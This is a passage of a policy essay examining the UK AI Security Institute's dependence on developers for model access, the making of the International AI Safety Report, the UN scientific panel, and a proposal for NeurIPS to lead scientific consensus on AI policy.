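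Members of Parliament have had less access to the institute than the prime minister has. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet it in July and was still waiting for confirmation almost two months later. Expertise is also scarce among ministers. A Politico writer, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". He was presumably exaggerating, but if ministers don't know what to ask the institute's testers, having a hundred of them can't make up for it.

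### An institute that needs permission to test

UK AISI gets access to new models through voluntary agreements with their developers. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* summarises a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them.

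The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He admitted that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

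An institute in this position has a conflict of interest even if none of its staff own shares in AI companies. If it embarrasses a company, the company may delay its access to the next model, so the institute has a reason to soften its findings. It does not seem to have done so yet, since the New York Times reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it still relies on companies' goodwill for access to each new model. Clifford's new job at Anthropic is to deal with governments like Britain's.

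### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Most countries can't afford an institute like Britain's, but they can use the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit in Britain, and the first full edition came out in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the report was produced. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was one of the report's writers, calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy.

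Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, led a group of 96 experts. The group included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers decided what the report would say.

The writers could use research that had not passed peer review. They judged each source on its originality and impact, and on how openly its authors described their methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. Using unreviewed research keeps the report more up to date in a field that relies on preprints, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement instead of a journal's.

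The report summarises evidence and identifies existing agreement without trying to create it. For example, it found broad agreement that people should judge the risk of openly releasing an AI model by the danger it adds to what already exists, called its *marginal* risk. Experts still disagreed about how large that danger was, so a legislator who learned only about the agreement might think the debate was settled.

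The second edition appeared in February 2026 and focused on emerging risks from the most capable systems. A narrower report is easier to keep up to date, but somebody has to decide which risks count as emerging. Officials may mistake that choice for a finding about which risks matter most.

### Objections to the panel and its chair

Bengio has strong public views on the report's subject. He was the lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024. He is co-president and scientific director of LawZero (2026), which aims to develop AI that is "safe-by-design" and was trying to raise more money in January 2026. If the report persuades governments that current safety methods are inadequate, LawZero's work will look more valuable. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that he slanted the report. He may well have founded LawZero because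 he already believed that current methods were inadequate.

Bengio's defenders can point to the report's other contributors, who include Deborah Raji, who had criticised Washington's attention to speculative disasters, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology". It is unlikely that all three would have agreed to be named on a report that simply promoted Bengio's views. Still, a list of contributors doesn't show whose view prevailed in each disagreement, or whether a sceptic wrote a chapter or just commented on it.

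The selection of writers is harder to defend. Thirty countries and three international bodies nominated the advisory panel, so if each chose one person, about 63 of the 96 experts joined some other way. A chair who invites people whose work he knows could easily end up with a group that shares his assumptions, even if he tries to include critics.

Preparing the report also takes over a hundred people many months, while companies replace their models every few months. Bengio's team has responded by publishing shorter updates between editions since October 2025. These help with new test results, but they can't give an official an answer on the day a company announces a model. UK AISI's six-day turnaround on Mythos was much closer to what an official would need.

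### The UN panel and the NeurIPS proposal

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of evidence without policy recommendations. The panel can claim to represent far more countries than Bengio's group, but the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 over American objections. The US government, which has the most influence over the leading AI companies, may therefore be among the least willing to listen to it. Bommasani had already noted that the panel's future might be in jeopardy after Donald Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025.

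Bommasani wants scientists to go beyond summarising evidence and work out what they agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, lead this work. It could start with a standing working group, a set of papers on disputed questions, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and gender. The experts argue until they agree. If they can't, they describe their uncertainty on a standard scale and attach the dissenters' comments. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

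One of Bommasani's examples is the amount of computation above which a law should apply to an AI model, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's order and California's SB 53. Some researchers support such thresholds if governments design them well, others think they are a poor guide to danger, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. A legislator with only one adviser might hear one of these views and assume that most experts share it. A survey at NeurIPS could show her how many researchers hold each view.

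Bommasani expects researchers to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has taken on new subjects throughout its history. Others think researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that people who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree that the world needs better ways to measure them.

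The comparison with climate science has limits. The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. Bommasani also accepts the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes and can play down extreme ones. This problem seems more serious for AI because experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus statement might leave out the possibility that a government most needs to consider.

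AI companies also fund much of NeurIPS and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules can stop a researcher from reviewing a colleague's work, but it is less clear how they would apply to a survey on regulation in which thousands of respondents work for AI companies.

### What stays concentrated

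Adding experts does little to correct mistakes that they all share. With the correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example, averaging the estimates of even 96 advisers would cut the variance by just under 40% compared with a single adviser. Panel members who all rely on what AI companies choose to publish could make highly correlated errors, however many countries they come from. UK AISI can reduce this problem by running its own tests and publishing the results, as long as the companies let it.

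Several of these bodies also share people. Bengio leads the report and sits on the NeurIPS advisory board. Bommasani helped write the report, and the acknowledgements in his proposal include Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Ollie Ilott, a British official. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ilott now runs the team that Leung advises. DSIT published the 2025 report and also housed UK AISI. These ties probably help, since people who know each other can organise a report with 96 contributors more quickly. But if the report, the institute and the prime minister's adviser all agree, officials should not treat them as three independent sources.

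Few ministers will read a long scientific report, so somebody has to tell them what is in it. The IPCC's scientists have a veto over its summary, but not over a note that a minister's adviser writes about that summary, and the adviser could still leave out the minority view.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison between panels and individual advisers. Britain and the United States differ in too many ways for UK AISI's record to show which works better, and Tizard's committee succeeded with radar, which was much easier to test than Lindemann's claim about German morale. A government could run a comparison using 60 technical questions whose answers it will know within six months, such as whether the next generation of models will pass a particular test. It could send a random half to a single adviser and the rest to a panel of five, then compare how accurate the answers were, how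 long they took and how many caveats reached the minister. The trial couldn't include whether people will lose control of AI, because the answer may not be known within six months.
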